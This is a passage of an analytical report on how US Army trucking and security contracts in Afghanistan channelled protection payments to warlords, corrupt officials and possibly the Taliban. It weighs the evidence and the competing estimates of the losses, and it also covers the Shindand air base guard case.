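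The estimate is doubtful because nobody recorded how the contractors reached it, and they were using it to argue for bigger guns. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers accuse military of disregarding warnings on payoffs in Afghanistan* (2010), HNT cost about $700,000 a day, or $4.9 million a week. If the estimate was right, at least a third of the contract money was going to insurgents. The estimate works out to roughly $900 to $1,400 a truck over 6,000 to 8,000 missions a month, which is about what warlords charged for an escort, so the contractors may have been counting everything they paid for protection, whoever received it. But even a tenth of the estimate would have been $8 million to $10 million a year, which was surely worth looking into.

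Koger and Elwell remembered the meeting differently. Koger did not recall seeing the notes but called their account accurate. He said he had been "extremely concerned", but had assumed the problem was years old and that someone would have solved it already if they could. Elwell said the notes misrepresented his remarks. He agreed that contractors had complained about protection payments, at that meeting and many others, but insisted they had never said the money was going to insurgents. He also thought some of them mistook payments to local tribes for payments to the enemy, and that many former Taliban now did legitimate security work.

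Elwell had a point about the vocabulary. *The Price of Afghan Security* (2010), from ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that people in Afghanistan used "Taliban", "insurgents" and "warlords" for the same groups. But the program manager had e-mailed him notes containing the phrase about funding the insurgency, so he could at least have asked what it meant.

Refusing the weapons was defensible, because the Army did not know who the guards were. The officers could still have asked each company whom it was paying and how much. Instead, Elwell told the contractors that they had known the risks when they signed, and Koger told them that nothing in the contract authorized "extortion money". That was correct, but it did not help a company whose trucks were waiting at a warlord's checkpoint.

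### The investigators and the white papers

That month, a criminal investigation task force under the Army's Criminal Investigation Command interviewed the contractors. They found the investigators well informed. One company's representative said he was worried that a subcontractor was paying warlords and insurgents, and the investigators asked for his subcontractors' names. Another company's representative said he expected attacks on his trucks if his company did not pay particular security providers.

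That summer Army investigators prepared a briefing titled "Host Nation Trucking Payments to Insurgents" for senior commanders. They estimated the going rate for protection at $1,500 to $2,500 a truck, DeYoung reported. The contractors heard nothing more. One e-mailed the contracting officer months later to ask what had happened and got no reply.

In June 2010 the command said that the investigators' criminal case was still open, according to The Nation's *US Funds the Taliban, II*. Such cases are slow and often secret, so it would be unfair to say that the investigators did nothing. But the commanders did not have to wait for a conviction. If they thought the briefing was credible, they could have escorted convoys on the worst roads or demanded the names of everyone guarding the convoys.

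So many companies were refusing missions to Helmand province that the battalion asked them to explain why in writing. One replied that cash was often the most effective security, and that some carriers were paying up to $15,000 a truck to reach Dwyer and other southern bases. That may have been the price of the whole trip, since another prime contractor was paying its trucking subcontractor $14,500. The company added that military escorts would end the extortion but lead to more attacks. Another manager wrote on July 18 that companies believed part of their security bill was going as bribes to local commanders, "and therefore inevitably to the enemy".

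The Army pressed the companies to run the missions anyway. The Defense Department turned down one prime contractor's formal request for a higher price to cover "special security". There was a good argument for refusing, since a higher price would have put more money into the same system. But the department did not provide other protection either, so the contractors had to find the money themselves.

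### "Shake down money"

On September 2 a contracting officer e-mailed Colonel Daniel Cottrell, the senior contracting official for Afghanistan. He wrote that to reach certain bases, contractors had to pay a toll, hire the local elder as an escort or take a very roundabout route. Cottrell could have changed the contract or asked the command for escorts. The following January he told House staff that security was the prime contractors' responsibility.

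Two days after that e-mail, managers from one prime contractor visited the Armed Contractor Oversight Directorate at Camp Eggers in Kabul. They said their company had to pay to cross Taliban-controlled areas unless its own guards could carry heavier weapons. The country manager recalled that the staff were "stunned" and promised to tell their superiors. The directorate's former head remembered several such meetings and said he had passed the information on, but would not say to whom. The directorate reported to Major General John MacDonald, deputy commander of US forces in Afghanistan, and the former head said he had updated MacDonald weekly on the contractors' concerns, so the warnings probably reached him.

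The directorate was responsible for tracking the guards. It could not watch the roads, but it could have compared the companies guarding each prime contractor's convoys with the list of licensed companies and told the contracting officers about any that were not on it. Instead it kept reporting the problem. On December 11 it mentioned "illicit pay-off strategies" and the funding of warlords in its weekly report, and a week later a senior officer there asked for an urgent meeting about handing the convoys over to the Afghan army. But by late January its new director, Colonel Son Le, saw no major cause for concern. He and Cottrell pointed out that the contractors were very good at getting supplies to difficult places and that the Army had few other ways to do it.

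On September 10 Koger had e-mailed all the HNT contractors under the subject line "Shake down money", asking about payments for protection or safe passage. The answers were for a briefing to officers between the ranks of colonel and major general, so someone senior apparently wanted them. The contractors remembered getting the e-mail, and the executives of one company debated whether to reply, but apparently nobody did. Koger later remembered neither the e-mail nor any replies. He guessed that someone else in the battalion had asked him to send it because he was often in touch with the companies. Whoever wanted the answers could have set a deadline or questioned the managers one at a time, but there is no evidence that anyone followed up.

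### Why the warnings led nowhere

The Army had trouble seeing what happened on the roads. Koger, who said the battalion had "zero visibility" into the subcontractors, rarely left Bagram during his year in Afghanistan. Lieutenant Colonel Todd Lewis, who managed HNT for the command above the battalion, could not get permission to visit the main highways because the trip would have needed too much protection. He took an armored vehicle to see whether Afghan soldiers were collecting bribes outside Kandahar Airfield, but the soldiers behaved differently while he was there. Elwell wanted to investigate illegal police checkpoints in the same area but found that they kept moving.

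But the Army could have learned a good deal about the payments without watching the roads. The prime contractors kept names, prices and invoices in their offices, some of which were in the United States. The officers who managed HNT had little reason to seek out these records.

Their job was to deliver supplies. Elwell said that investigating the payments was "way, way, way, way above my level", and that his job was to get insulating foam for tents to Dwyer so that Marines did not suffer heat exhaustion. If he had held up a convoy to ask who was guarding it, the Marines would have gone without the foam and he would have had to explain why, but nobody would have traced a bomb bought with the convoy's money back to his battalion. Senior officers had similar priorities. Brigadier General John Nicholson of the Joint Staff told the June 2010 hearing that his office's most important question was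 whether the product had arrived on time, according to Common Dreams (2010), a news site.

Short tours made it easier to leave the problem for someone else. In November 2009, after the first press reports about the payments, a contracting officer reassured his successor by e-mail: "You're almost done buddy, and these issues ain't on us." A senior defense official later told DeYoung that the overseers should be "fired and sent home" for tolerating payments to the enemy in exchange for "better snacks". That description was unfair, since the same trucks carried fuel and ammunition. Firing the overseers would not have helped much if the Army had kept judging their replacements by deliveries.

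The contractors had good reason not to put too much in writing, because documenting the payments meant admitting that they had broken the contract's security rules. Elwell had warned them that he would have to report any such violation to the contracting office, which could only punish them. Yet he treated anything outside "official correspondence" as rumor, and Lewis, who also asked the companies to document the payments, said he never received the hard evidence he needed to act.

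This may be why managers who talked freely in meetings did not answer Koger's e-mail. A company that replied alone risked a penalty, while competitors that kept quiet could take over its missions. If the Army then fixed the problem, all of them would benefit. The managers might have answered if the Army had promised not to use their answers against them, although Koger probably could not have made that promise himself.

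The risk of a penalty does not excuse the battalion, though. The House staff found no contractor that had clearly set out its concerns in writing for senior commanders, but the battalion itself had received a presentation, meeting notes and the explanations it had asked for, all in writing.

### Could the Army look below the prime contractors?

The military argued that contracting rules might bar it from looking into the prime contractors' subcontractors, and this defense had some merit. Under privity of contract, officers could not simply give orders to a trucking broker. If they had directed subcontractors anyway, a prime contractor could have blamed the Army for a late delivery.

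But privity does not stop the government from asking a prime contractor questions, and officers did ask, as in Koger's e-mail. In December 2009, one company sent two inconsistent lists of guards in response to questions from the battalion and the contracting office. Elwell also kept reminding the companies that their guards had to be licensed and vetted, which suggests that the guards were the Army's concern.

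Gary Motsek of the Pentagon acknowledged to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that, in Watan's case, the Defense Department's rules on guards also covered subcontractors. When General David Petraeus announced the task force that would trace the money, in June 2010, he said it would examine "the subcontractors to the subcontractors" and did not suggest that the law had to change first.

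The legal argument better explains why no office thought the job was its own. The department's July 2009 instruction on private guards did not clearly put anyone in charge of enforcing it. The battalion could leave the matter to the contracting officers, who relied on the battalion's reports. One senior defense official in Afghanistan, however, told the House staff that the contracting officers "intentionally turn a blind eye" and refused to look past the prime contractors.

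### How much was really hidden?

Hidden information only partly explains the payments. By the end of 2009 the battalion, its higher command, the contracting officers, the oversight directorate and the criminal investigators had all heard about them. The Nation had published the story in November, and on December 3 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told a Senate committee that protection money was one of the Taliban's major sources of funding. Even so, Lieutenant General William Phillips, a senior Army procurement official, told the June 2010 hearing that he had been "personally unaware" of such allegations. That may well be true, since he worked in Washington and there is no record of a contractor's warning reaching him.

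The Army did not know exactly who was getting the money, how much they got, or whether any of it reached the Taliban, and officials could not punish a company on rumor alone. Motsek told the same hearing that investigators might not have had enough evidence to act in every case, according to the Army news service report *Officials testify to Congress on convoys in Afghanistan* (Fogle, 2010).

But some of the missing details were easy to get. Congressman John Tierney told the hearing that his staff had arranged a meeting with a warlord, evidently Ruhullah, with one e-mail. Other details arrived without anyone looking for them. The Nation quotes an e-mail from a contractor to the logistics headquarters at Bagram that listed prices "to the Taliban" of $500 a truck from Kandahar to Herat and $50 from Kabul to Ghazni.

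An analyst at Bagram could have checked the contractors' July estimate against those prices. Even if all 8,000 trucks in a busy month had paid $500 each, the total would have been less than $1 million a week, or about half the estimate. Either the estimate was too high or the companies were paying other people as well. The Army could have asked the companies which it was without a combat mission.

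The Army may not have wanted the answer, because it would then have had to choose between unpleasant options. Vanda Felbab-Brown, a Brookings Institution expert on Afghanistan's illicit economies, told ASIS that the military could escort the convoys with overwhelming force or keep paying local leaders, which she considered to some extent "an inevitable part of war". Escorts would have taken soldiers away from the surge, and some commanders might reasonably have preferred to pay. But then someone senior should have made that decision and set limits, such as which warlords could be paid and how much. The senior official in Afghanistan said that the department had discussed the payments at length and kept "punting the issue down the road". He thought it would take "a major shock to the system" to change how HNT worked.

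## Tracing the money: did it reach the Taliban?

In 2009, HNT contractors told the Army they were paying warlords, and many believed the warlords paid the Taliban. A reporter and congressional staff publicly investigated this before the military produced its own trace of the money.

### A magazine article and 25,000 pages

In his November 2009 cover story for The Nation, *How the US Funds the Taliban*, Aram Roston reported that US military officials in Kabul thought at least 10 percent of the Pentagon's logistics contracts, or hundreds of millions of dollars, went to insurgents. One official said 10 to 20 percent, but added that his intelligence officer would say closer to 10. None of them explained how they reached their estimates. The dollar figure was probably based on the contracts' ceilings. Ten percent of HNT's $2.16 billion ceiling is $216 million, but the Army ultimately paid about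 $700 million, and 10 percent of that is $70 million.

The interviews were more useful than the estimates. Mike Hanna, a project manager at Afghan American Army Services, said it cost about $800 a truck to move ten trucks through an area, and more if they carried fuel or military vehicles. A woman who owned a trucking business said her security company dealt directly with Taliban leaders in the south, who sent two armed vehicles, one for the front of the convoy and one for the back. Her drivers would have seen the escort, so this is about as close to a first-hand account as the article gets.

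Roston also noted that Ahmed Rateb Popal, the co-owner of Watan, had interpreted for the Taliban's ambassador to Pakistan in October 2001. That shows an old connection, but not that Popal was paying the Taliban eight years later. Roston wrote that it was impossible to know whether Ruhullah, Watan's commander on Highway 1, had ties to the Taliban.

Congressman John Tierney's staff opened a preliminary inquiry the same month. In December he told The Nation (2009) that testimony from "a couple of whistleblowers" and other evidence justified a full investigation. He asked the Defense Department and the eight prime contractors for documents and got more than 25,000 pages. Republican and Democratic staff formally interviewed 31 witnesses, including officers, contractors, security providers and experts on Afghan corruption. The department allowed only preliminary interviews with three senior officials.

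The department also held back Army investigators' 2009 briefing on payments to insurgents until June 14, 2010, eight days before the staff's hearing. According to DeYoung, the department sent the staff a second copy for public use, with most or all of every page blacked out. A department lawyer warned that releasing the full version could damage open criminal investigations and relations with Afghanistan. The staff left the briefing out of their report.

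The House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs was firm in its report about the warlords' protection racket and the Army's failure to deal with it, but more careful about the Taliban. It called protection payments a "significant potential source of funding" for the Taliban, and acknowledged that it had found no direct evidence of such payments.

Others described the evidence less carefully than the House staff had. Tierney told a hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform in September 2011 that his investigation had found a supply chain that relied on "paying the enemy". DeYoung wrote that the House report had identified Watan as paying Taliban commanders, but the staff had suspected those payments without establishing them. Jason Chaffetz, the Republican who chaired the hearing, was more accurate when he said that the anecdotal evidence was substantial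 but that there was no smoking gun.

### What the House staff had

The staff's best document was an incident report from late 2007, before HNT began. In it, a contractor's security manager wrote that a Taliban commander had sent a message through the trucking company, demanding payment for safe passage and threatening attacks otherwise. The report is good evidence that the Taliban demanded money from convoys, but it does not show that anyone paid. Direct evidence of payment would have been something like a bank record or a witness who had handed over the money.

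Several people in the business told the staff what they thought of Ruhullah. A former program manager with long military experience had "no doubt whatsoever" that he collaborated with insurgents. A security executive thought that Ruhullah sold weapons to the Taliban when it suited him but was not on their side. A former employee of a company that used Watan gave the most specific account, saying that Ruhullah paid only those Taliban who were persistent enough to cause him trouble, and that many of the firefights were really negotiations over the fee. That would explain how he could both fight the Taliban and pay them, but the House report does not mention anyone who had seen him pay them.

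The staff also reasoned from what the Taliban did in other industries. The Taliban made nearly $300 million a year from opium, by one estimate, and took protection money from builders and phone companies. In several provinces they ordered the phone companies to shut down their networks every night. When the companies kept them running at the government's request, attackers destroyed 40 towers, which cost $400,000 each, and killed some of the companies' employees, and the government stopped asking. An organization that could do this to phone companies would surely try to collect from convoys too, but the Taliban's income from phone towers doesn't show how much they collected from convoys.

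Many people believed that the Taliban were being paid, but not all of them had reached that view independently. The House staff noted that the Army's logistics officers had got the idea largely from the contractors. Afghan intelligence might have been a separate source. A senior Afghan security official told Roston that two years earlier the country's intelligence service had given the Americans "very detailed" reports about the Taliban's income from convoys, but Roston had only the official's word for what the reports contained.

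The staff also received classified briefings but left them out of the public report, so the intelligence agencies may have known more than it shows.

### Were the Taliban too divided to buy?

Like Ruhullah and the Popals, Ahmed Wali Karzai denied that convoy guards paid the Taliban, and he gave the fullest argument that it could not be done. He told the House staff that the Taliban might have one leadership in Pakistan, but nobody controlled all the different tribes and groups along a 400-kilometer road. He described a man in Helmand who bought 30 dump trucks and paid one Taliban commander to let them through. A second commander heard about it and burned all the trucks. Karzai also said that a Taliban religious ruling amounted to a "license to steal from Americans", so hundreds of groups were trying to steal from the convoys and the guards had to fight their way past.

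This argument has some merit. If many groups can each stop a truck, paying one of them does not secure safe passage. Their combined demands may also exceed what safe passage is worth. Suppose it is worth $2,000 a truck to a trucking company. A single group that controlled the whole road would have to charge less than that to get any business. But ten groups that each wanted $300 would cost the company $3,000, and it would do better to fight or keep its trucks at home.

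But in Karzai's own story a Taliban commander took the money. The story is evidence that paying everyone was hard, and also that some commanders would take payment. The divisions among the Taliban could have made a middleman more valuable. A trucking company at Bagram had no way to know which groups were active near Ghazni in a given week. A man with 600 guards along the road might know, and could pay the two or three groups that mattered. This is roughly what the former employee said Ruhullah did.

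Rashid Popal's claim that the Taliban would not take money from "infidels" is weaker. The House report quotes a Taliban member who told an interviewer that American dollars financed the movement, and that most of them passed through tribal chiefs and local officials. He was probably boasting about the amount, but he did not object to taking American money.

### Following $7.4 million

The military could investigate in ways that the House staff could not. Its Task Force 2010 started work in July 2010, according to Breaking Defense (2012). One of the task force's aims, according to the Congressional Research Service, was to see how money flowed among subcontractors. The unit included soldiers, contracting specialists, auditors, criminal investigators, and officials from the FBI, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies. It also hired forensic accountants, who use bank and business records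 to reconstruct where money went. They followed payments through Afghan and foreign financial networks. Gary Motsek of the Pentagon told the 2011 hearing that this was probably the toughest part of the job.

The task force was looking for what officials called "reverse money laundering". Ordinary laundering passes dirty money through honest-looking businesses until it seems clean. Here the money started clean, as a US Treasury payment for trucking, and became dirty somewhere among the subcontractors, so an auditor who checked only the prime contractor's invoices might find nothing wrong.

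DeYoung saw a summary of the results from May 2011, which included this case:

1. One of the eight prime contractors received a payment of $7.4 million.
2. The prime contractor paid a subcontractor.
3. The subcontractor hired other subcontractors to supply trucks.
4. The truck suppliers deposited money in the account of an Afghan National Police commander, who guaranteed safe passage for the convoys.
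5. Someone withdrew $3.3 million from the account in 27 transactions, or about $122,000 at a time.
6. The $3.3 million reached insurgents as weapons, explosives and cash.

This evidence is much better than anything in the House report. Tierney complained that the task force had taken a year to reach conclusions his staff had already published, but his staff had only suspected that the money got this far.

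The case also undermines Rashid Popal's distinction between bribing officials and paying the Taliban, because here the insurgents got their money through a bribe to an official. The truck suppliers may have believed they were paying only the police.

The last step is harder to check than the first five, which would normally leave records at a bank or in a company's books. Bank records don't show where cash goes after it is withdrawn. DeYoung attributes the tracing of the $3.3 million to intelligence officials. They may have had excellent sources, but the article does not describe them.

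The commander's account already held large sums from other subcontractors, so we also can't divide $3.3 million by $7.4 million and conclude that 45 percent of the payment reached insurgents. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the account held $8 million from other subcontractors and the truck suppliers in this case added $2 million. If the commander then withdrew $3.3 million for insurgents, that could include all of the truck suppliers' $2 million or none of it.

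- If every withdrawal takes a proportional share of the whole account, $660,000.
- If the newest money leaves first, $2 million.
- If the oldest money leaves first, nothing.

An accountant could defend any of these rules, and no bank record would show which one was right.

Trucking prices allow a better estimate of how much went to protection. Army investigators put protection at $1,500 to $2,500 a truck, and one prime contractor was paying its trucking subcontractor $14,500 a truck for trips to the south. On those figures, protection took 10 to 17 percent of the price of a trip. The same share of $7.4 million would be $0.8 million to $1.3 million, or somewhat less after the prime contractor had taken its cut. Most of the $3.3 million therefore probably came from other subcontractors. If so, money from several chains was collecting in the same policeman's account.

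Overall, the summary found "documented, credible evidence" that four of the eight prime contractors were involved in a criminal enterprise "or support for the enemy". The "or" means that some of the four may have been involved only in ordinary crime. The summary did not identify the companies implicated in payments to insurgents or give the total that insurgents had received.

### Companies on two tiers

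Other task force documents, which CBS News described in August 2011, covered the three tiers of subcontractors under Guzar Mir Bacha Kot Transportation, a prime contractor. Four companies appeared on both the first and second tiers, and together they collected $14.2 million.

The task force regarded this as profiteering through dummy companies. A man who owns two companies can have the first hire the second and take a fee through each for passing on the job, which leaves less for the driver. Chaffetz complained at the 2011 hearing that some people in the HNT chains had been paying themselves "again and again".

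Some of it could have an innocent explanation. Trucks were scarce, so a company might carry one load directly for the prime contractor and the next for another subcontractor that had run short. The $14.2 million is not a measure of profit, since it presumably had to cover fuel and drivers' pay. It might also count some dollars twice, once when the first company received them and again when it passed them to the second. CBS News did not connect any of it to insurgents.

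The documents on HEB, another prime contractor, contain a blunter accusation, that it paid "malign actors" directly. They list $1.7 million that went to Ruhullah. At the hearing, Tierney said Ruhullah had passed this money on to malign actors, but in CBS News's account Ruhullah was himself the malign actor. Officials used the term for both insurgents and criminals, so money could be counted as lost to malign actors even if none of it reached the Taliban.

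### What the totals add up to

By 2011 the task force had reviewed active contracts worth $31 billion and estimated that $360 million had ended up with the Taliban, criminals and local power brokers with ties to both. (The Commission on Wartime Contracting's estimate that at least $31 billion was lost to waste and fraud in Iraq and Afghanistan is a different figure that happens to be the same size.) More than half of the $360 million, over $180 million, had gone through HNT. Set against Kim Denver's total of about $700 million for HNT payments, that gives two very different rates:

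$360 million ÷ $31 billion = 1.2 percent of all the contracts reviewed

$180 million ÷ $700 million = 26 percent of HNT payments

The $31 billion is probably what the contracts could be worth in total, while the $700 million is what the Army had paid, so the two figures are not quite comparable. HNT's loss is about 8 percent of its $2.16 billion ceiling. The remaining contracts lost about $180 million out of $28.8 billion, or 0.6 percent, so HNT's loss rate still looks about 13 times higher. Some of that difference may come from where the task force looked, since HNT was one of its main projects.

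The 26 percent is rough, because the two figures may cover different periods. The task force's documents date from early 2011, and DeYoung reported that the Army had paid less than $600 million through March of that year. If the losses run only to March, the rate is at least 30 percent, and it is higher still if they cover a single year of payments.

A senior military official in Kabul told the Associated Press that only a small percentage of the $360 million had reached the Taliban and other insurgents, and that criminals and power brokers had taken most of it through profiteering, bribery and extortion. The official would not give a breakdown. If the insurgents' share was, for example, 10 percent, they received $36 million. If the share was the same for HNT, about $18 million of that came from HNT, or 2.6 percent of what the Army paid.

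Spread over two years, $18 million would be about 3 percent of the Taliban's estimated income from opium. That is hard to reconcile with Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's statement that protection money was one of their major sources of funding, although she was talking about more than one contract. But a few million dollars buys a lot of homemade bombs. Brigadier General Stephen Townsend told the 2011 hearing that he could not quantify how much of the money was going to the insurgency, but that some certainly was and that any amount was too much.

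The HNT total may help explain the contractors' claim in July 2009 that they were funding the insurgency with $1.6 million to $2 million a week. At that rate, payments over the 100 weeks from the start of HNT to the end of March 2011 would total $160 million to $200 million. The task force's figure of just over $180 million is in the middle of that range, but it covers criminals and power brokers as well as insurgents. The match could be a coincidence, particularly as the task force also included profiteering. Still, it fits the suspicion that the contractors had counted all their protection payments as funding for the insurgency.

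Money was also lost to theft, which the official's list of profiteering, bribery and extortion does not mention. Denver said the Army had imposed about $145 million in HNT penalties and withheld payments for problems such as lost and stolen goods. Tierney produced a Defense Department list of 1,100 fuel trucks that had lost a total of 5.4 million gallons. He said the penalty for failing to deliver a full load was $25,000, while the fuel was worth more than $40,000 on the street. Anyone who sold the load and paid the penalty would therefore gain at least $15,000. Nobody at the hearing knew who had bought the fuel or where the money went.

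### The 40 percent estimate

A far higher estimate appeared in 2019 in the Washington Post's Afghanistan Papers, a series based on interviews that SIGAR held with officials between 2014 and 2018. *Consumed by corruption* (Whitlock, 2019) cites Gert Berthold, a forensic accountant who served on a military task force in Afghanistan from 2010 to 2012 and helped analyze 3,000 Defense Department contracts worth $106 billion. Berthold said that about 40 percent of the money ended up with insurgents, criminal syndicates or corrupt Afghan officials. Former Afghan ministers told his team that this estimate was too low.

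SIGAR's *Corruption in Conflict* (2016) cites an unnamed former official of Task Force 2010, who recalled that 18 percent of the money in 3,000 contracts had gone to the Taliban, the Haqqani network (an allied insurgent group) and other insurgents. This figure and the percentage above probably come from the same review, and may even come from the same person, because the number of contracts is the same.

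Taken literally, these percentages are very hard to believe. Forty percent of $106 billion is $42 billion, and 18 percent is $19 billion. Insurgents with that much money would not have had to fight with homemade bombs. From American contracts alone, they would have received the equivalent of almost a year and a half of Afghanistan's economic output, or more than 60 years of their estimated opium income.

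The figures also clash with the task force's earlier results. HNT, the contract everyone was worried about, lost about a quarter of its payments to malign actors of all kinds. If the average for all contracts was 40 percent, HNT was better than average. And if the $31 billion in the first review was part of the $106 billion in the second, about $42 billion of the other $75 billion must have been lost, or 56 percent. Ordinary follow-up work does not usually raise an estimate from the first review's 1 percent to 56 percent, so the task force must have been measuring something else.

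Neither Whitlock nor SIGAR shows the calculation, so it is not clear what the 40 percent is a share of. It may be the money that reached Afghan companies, excluding what was spent on American staff and equipment. If that was only $10 billion of the $106 billion, which is purely a guess, the insurgents' 18 percent would be $1.8 billion. Over five years, that would be a little more than their estimated income from opium, which is still a lot but no longer absurd. Or the task force may have meant that 40 percent of the contracts had some link to malign actors, which an interviewer could easily mistake for 40 percent of the money.

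Berthold's main complaint was that the evidence was so damning that few American officials wanted to hear it. He had seen the contracts and the intelligence, so the complaint deserves to be taken seriously even if the 40 percent figure does not hold up. Even by Berthold's account, that figure includes the cuts taken by corrupt officials, so it should not be quoted as the share of American money that went to the Taliban.

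### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Estimate | Share of the money | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Military official in Kabul, quoted by Roston, 2009 | 10 to 20 percent, mostly in logistics | Insurgents |
| Task Force 2010, all contracts reviewed, from CBS News, 2011 | 1.2 percent | Insurgents, criminals and power brokers |
| Task Force 2010, HNT only, using Denver's total for payments, 2011 | About 26 percent | Insurgents, criminals and power brokers |
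| Former task force official, in SIGAR, 2016 | 18 percent | Insurgents |
| Berthold, in Whitlock, 2019 | About 40 percent | Insurgents, criminal syndicates and corrupt officials |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each one counts, as shown in the last column. A police chief who takes $5,000 to open a checkpoint counts toward Berthold's figure, but not toward the 18 percent unless he passes the money on. Some of the difference comes from the percentages having different denominators, as the two rates for 2011 show.

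The standard of proof probably differs too. The $360 million seems to be what the task force could identify, so it would leave out payments that left no trace. A Defense Department report cited by SIGAR found that the task force had improved the military's view of prime contractors but had less success with subcontractors, where most of this money changed hands. The true loss could therefore be well above 1.2 percent. The officials who talked to Roston were presumably guessing at the whole amount, including the part nobody had found.

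The task force could also have overstated the loss. If it treated all the money Ruhullah received as lost, it included the wages of several hundred guards. Ruhullah was the wrong man to pay, but his guards did get most of the trucks to Kandahar.

Even an exact figure for the insurgents' share would not show what effect the money had. Suppose a Taliban commander takes $10,000 to leave a convoy alone and spends it on explosives. The payment may save two drivers that day, but the explosives may kill three soldiers the next month. Without the payment, he might have raised the $10,000 from opium, or attacked the convoy and stolen the cargo. To work out whether the payments led to more deaths than they prevented, someone would have to know how the insurgents spent the money. The task force's accountants could trace $3.3 million out of a policeman's account, but they had no way to trace the insurgents'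 spending.

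## Guards at Shindand air base: a second subcontracting chain

At Shindand air base in Herat province, western Afghanistan, a security company found its guards through local warlords. The guards worked at an airfield with a US outpost at one end, whereas the trucking payments were made on roads that American soldiers seldom saw. The case therefore tests whether distance explains why the Army knew so little about those payments. The account comes from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010), which drew on more than 30 interviews and hundreds of thousands of pages of government and company documents.

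### How two warlords came to supply the guards

In March 2007 the US Air Force hired Environmental Chemical Corporation (ECC), a construction company, to expand the base for Afghanistan's air corps. On April 27 ECC hired ArmorGroup North America to guard the site, and eventually paid it about $5.1 million. ArmorGroup needed about 30 local guards at first and 44 later. It got half of them from each of two men, Timor Shah and Nadir Khan, whom its staff called "Mr. White" and "Mr. Pink" after characters in the film *Reservoir Dogs*. The chain looked like this:

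US Air Force → ECC → ArmorGroup → White and Pink → guards

The warlords' role in this chain was informal. ArmorGroup gave the guards their rifles and paid their wages directly. Its senior team leader at the base asked White and Pink whether they took a cut, and they said no. He later wrote that everyone White's successor had placed at the airfield "contributed to him". An ECC security manager described Pink as selling jobs for a kickback of a dollar a day. At that rate, 22 guards would bring in $22 a day, but by October 2008 about 500 local workers were expected at the airfield, and they would bring in $500 a day. The manager may not have meant the dollar literally, but control over hiring was clearly valuable.

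The same company's first security manager said that US military personnel had sent him to both men. The captain who led the US team at the outpost remembered recommending only Pink. He wanted somebody else to deal with the people looking for airfield jobs, who kept "bothering us while we were trying to do operations". He consulted village elders but not his own headquarters, and he did not suspect Pink of Taliban ties. He had offered Pink as a point of contact with the community and had not quite vouched for him as a supplier of armed men, but ECC could easily have understood the recommendation that way.

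### What the company and the soldiers knew

ArmorGroup called White and Pink "warlords" in its documents. In a March 2008 e-mail, the team leader wrote that White had returned to Afghanistan in 2003 on the Taliban's side and had begun cooperating with the Americans after being wounded. White was dead by the time of the e-mail, so it does not show what the company knew when it took on his men.

In its proposal, ArmorGroup had promised strict vetting, including signed declarations that the guards did not belong to the Taliban, but it could not produce records of such vetting for the warlords' men. The team leader said he had given the guards' names to the US military and heard nothing bad about them. The captain had never seen a list and did not know whether anyone on his team had.

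The military's rules on armed guards were slow to reach the subcontractors. In May 2007 the joint contracting command for Iraq and Afghanistan began requiring a plan for background checks on all armed employees, including subcontractors'. The Air Force had signed its contract with ECC two months earlier and did not add the new terms until March 2008. ECC then had to add them to its contract with ArmorGroup, and could not confirm that it had. Older rules already required companies to get permission before arming guards, but neither company could show that it had asked. The Pentagon's database of contractors did not list ArmorGroup's contract at Shindand.

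### The feud

On July 29, 2007, someone shot and wounded White as he went home from a meeting with ArmorGroup. Between nine and twelve armed guards loyal to him tried to leave their posts to take revenge. ECC reported that US forces then locked down the camp. The captain knew about the shooting, because American medics had treated White, but told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had never heard about the guards' attempt to leave.

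Eleven days later a bomb killed an ArmorGroup driver. The guards blamed Afghan soldiers in the watchtowers and got their weapons ready to attack them. ArmorGroup disarmed the night shift. The next day the captain heard about an altercation, but not that the guards had been disarmed. The company apparently dismissed nobody over either incident.

On December 12, Pink and his men ambushed White. Elders arranged a cease-fire in the local bazaar, but as the two men walked toward each other, Pink shot White three times, killing him. Local people soon reported that Pink was in a nearby village with Taliban fighters. Fearing revenge, ArmorGroup disarmed White's men, but it kept employing Pink's for more than five weeks. Its records show that it issued thousands of rounds to train the "pink party" in early January. It fired Pink's men on January 19, after interpreters and other guards reported that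 the men were sending Pink details of the company's movements and the airfield's security.

The Air Force knew about the killing almost at once. The next day ECC e-mailed the Air Force's project manager in Kabul that "two tribal warlords" supplied its labor and its security force was split evenly between them. The manager advised ECC to send the report to the contracting officer in San Antonio, Texas. The report prompted no wider discussion of whether to rely on warlords. The manager told the committee that his office left the prime contractor to vet such men and had no security expert in Afghanistan. He said the office would probably have discouraged him from getting involved in security because his job was to oversee construction.

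Pink's men were soon guarding Americans again. On January 25 EOD Technology, which had an Army contract to guard a police training center at Adraskan, just north of Shindand, hired several of them. Some had listed ArmorGroup on their applications, but EOD Technology did not ask it about them. One of EOD Technology's managers said it rarely called previous employers, and that security companies in Afghanistan competed too hard to talk to each other much. ArmorGroup's team leader said he had given US personnel at Shindand the men's names and photographs and told them where the men had gone. If so, the warning apparently did not reach EOD Technology, which told ABC News that the military had never raised such problems with it.

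US forces also came to see Pink as a danger. In May 2008 a new team at the outpost proposed him as a military target, calling him a "mid-level Taliban manager". Others thought he was just a criminal, and NATO headquarters rejected the proposal for lack of human intelligence.

### White's brother and the raid at Azizabad

The day after White's death, ArmorGroup and ECC met his brother Reza Khan, "Mr. White II", who took over as the supplier of guards. They knew little about him. ArmorGroup's team leader believed he was a police commander, while an ECC manager thought he owned electronics stores.

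In the summer of 2008 ArmorGroup Mine Action, a sister company, won a United Nations contract to clear explosives in the area and hired White II for security. This time the money went through the warlord, who received $12,350 a month to cover his own salary, 20 guards, cleaners, cooks and two vehicles. The company's country manager said he had "no idea" what White II did with the money, and a colleague heard that some of the guards had received nothing.

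An Army sergeant at the outpost heard that White II was giving contract money to Taliban commanders for weapons and ammunition. The sergeant said the information came from a single source, so "we really couldn't do anything". The outpost's senior intelligence officer, who arrived that July, did not know that White II supplied guards to the airfield next door.

On the night of August 21, 2008, US and Afghan forces went to the village of Azizabad to capture or kill Mullah Sadeq, a Taliban commander who organized roadside bombings. Sadeq was White II's nephew and was attending a meeting at White II's house, apparently alongside a ceremony in memory of the first White. The troops came under heavy fire and called in a gunship. The dead included White II and seven of the two companies' guards. Searchers found anti-tank mines, 4,000 rounds of machine-gun ammunition, ArmorGroup uniforms, a badge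 for the nearby base and what looked like rough sketches of the airfield.

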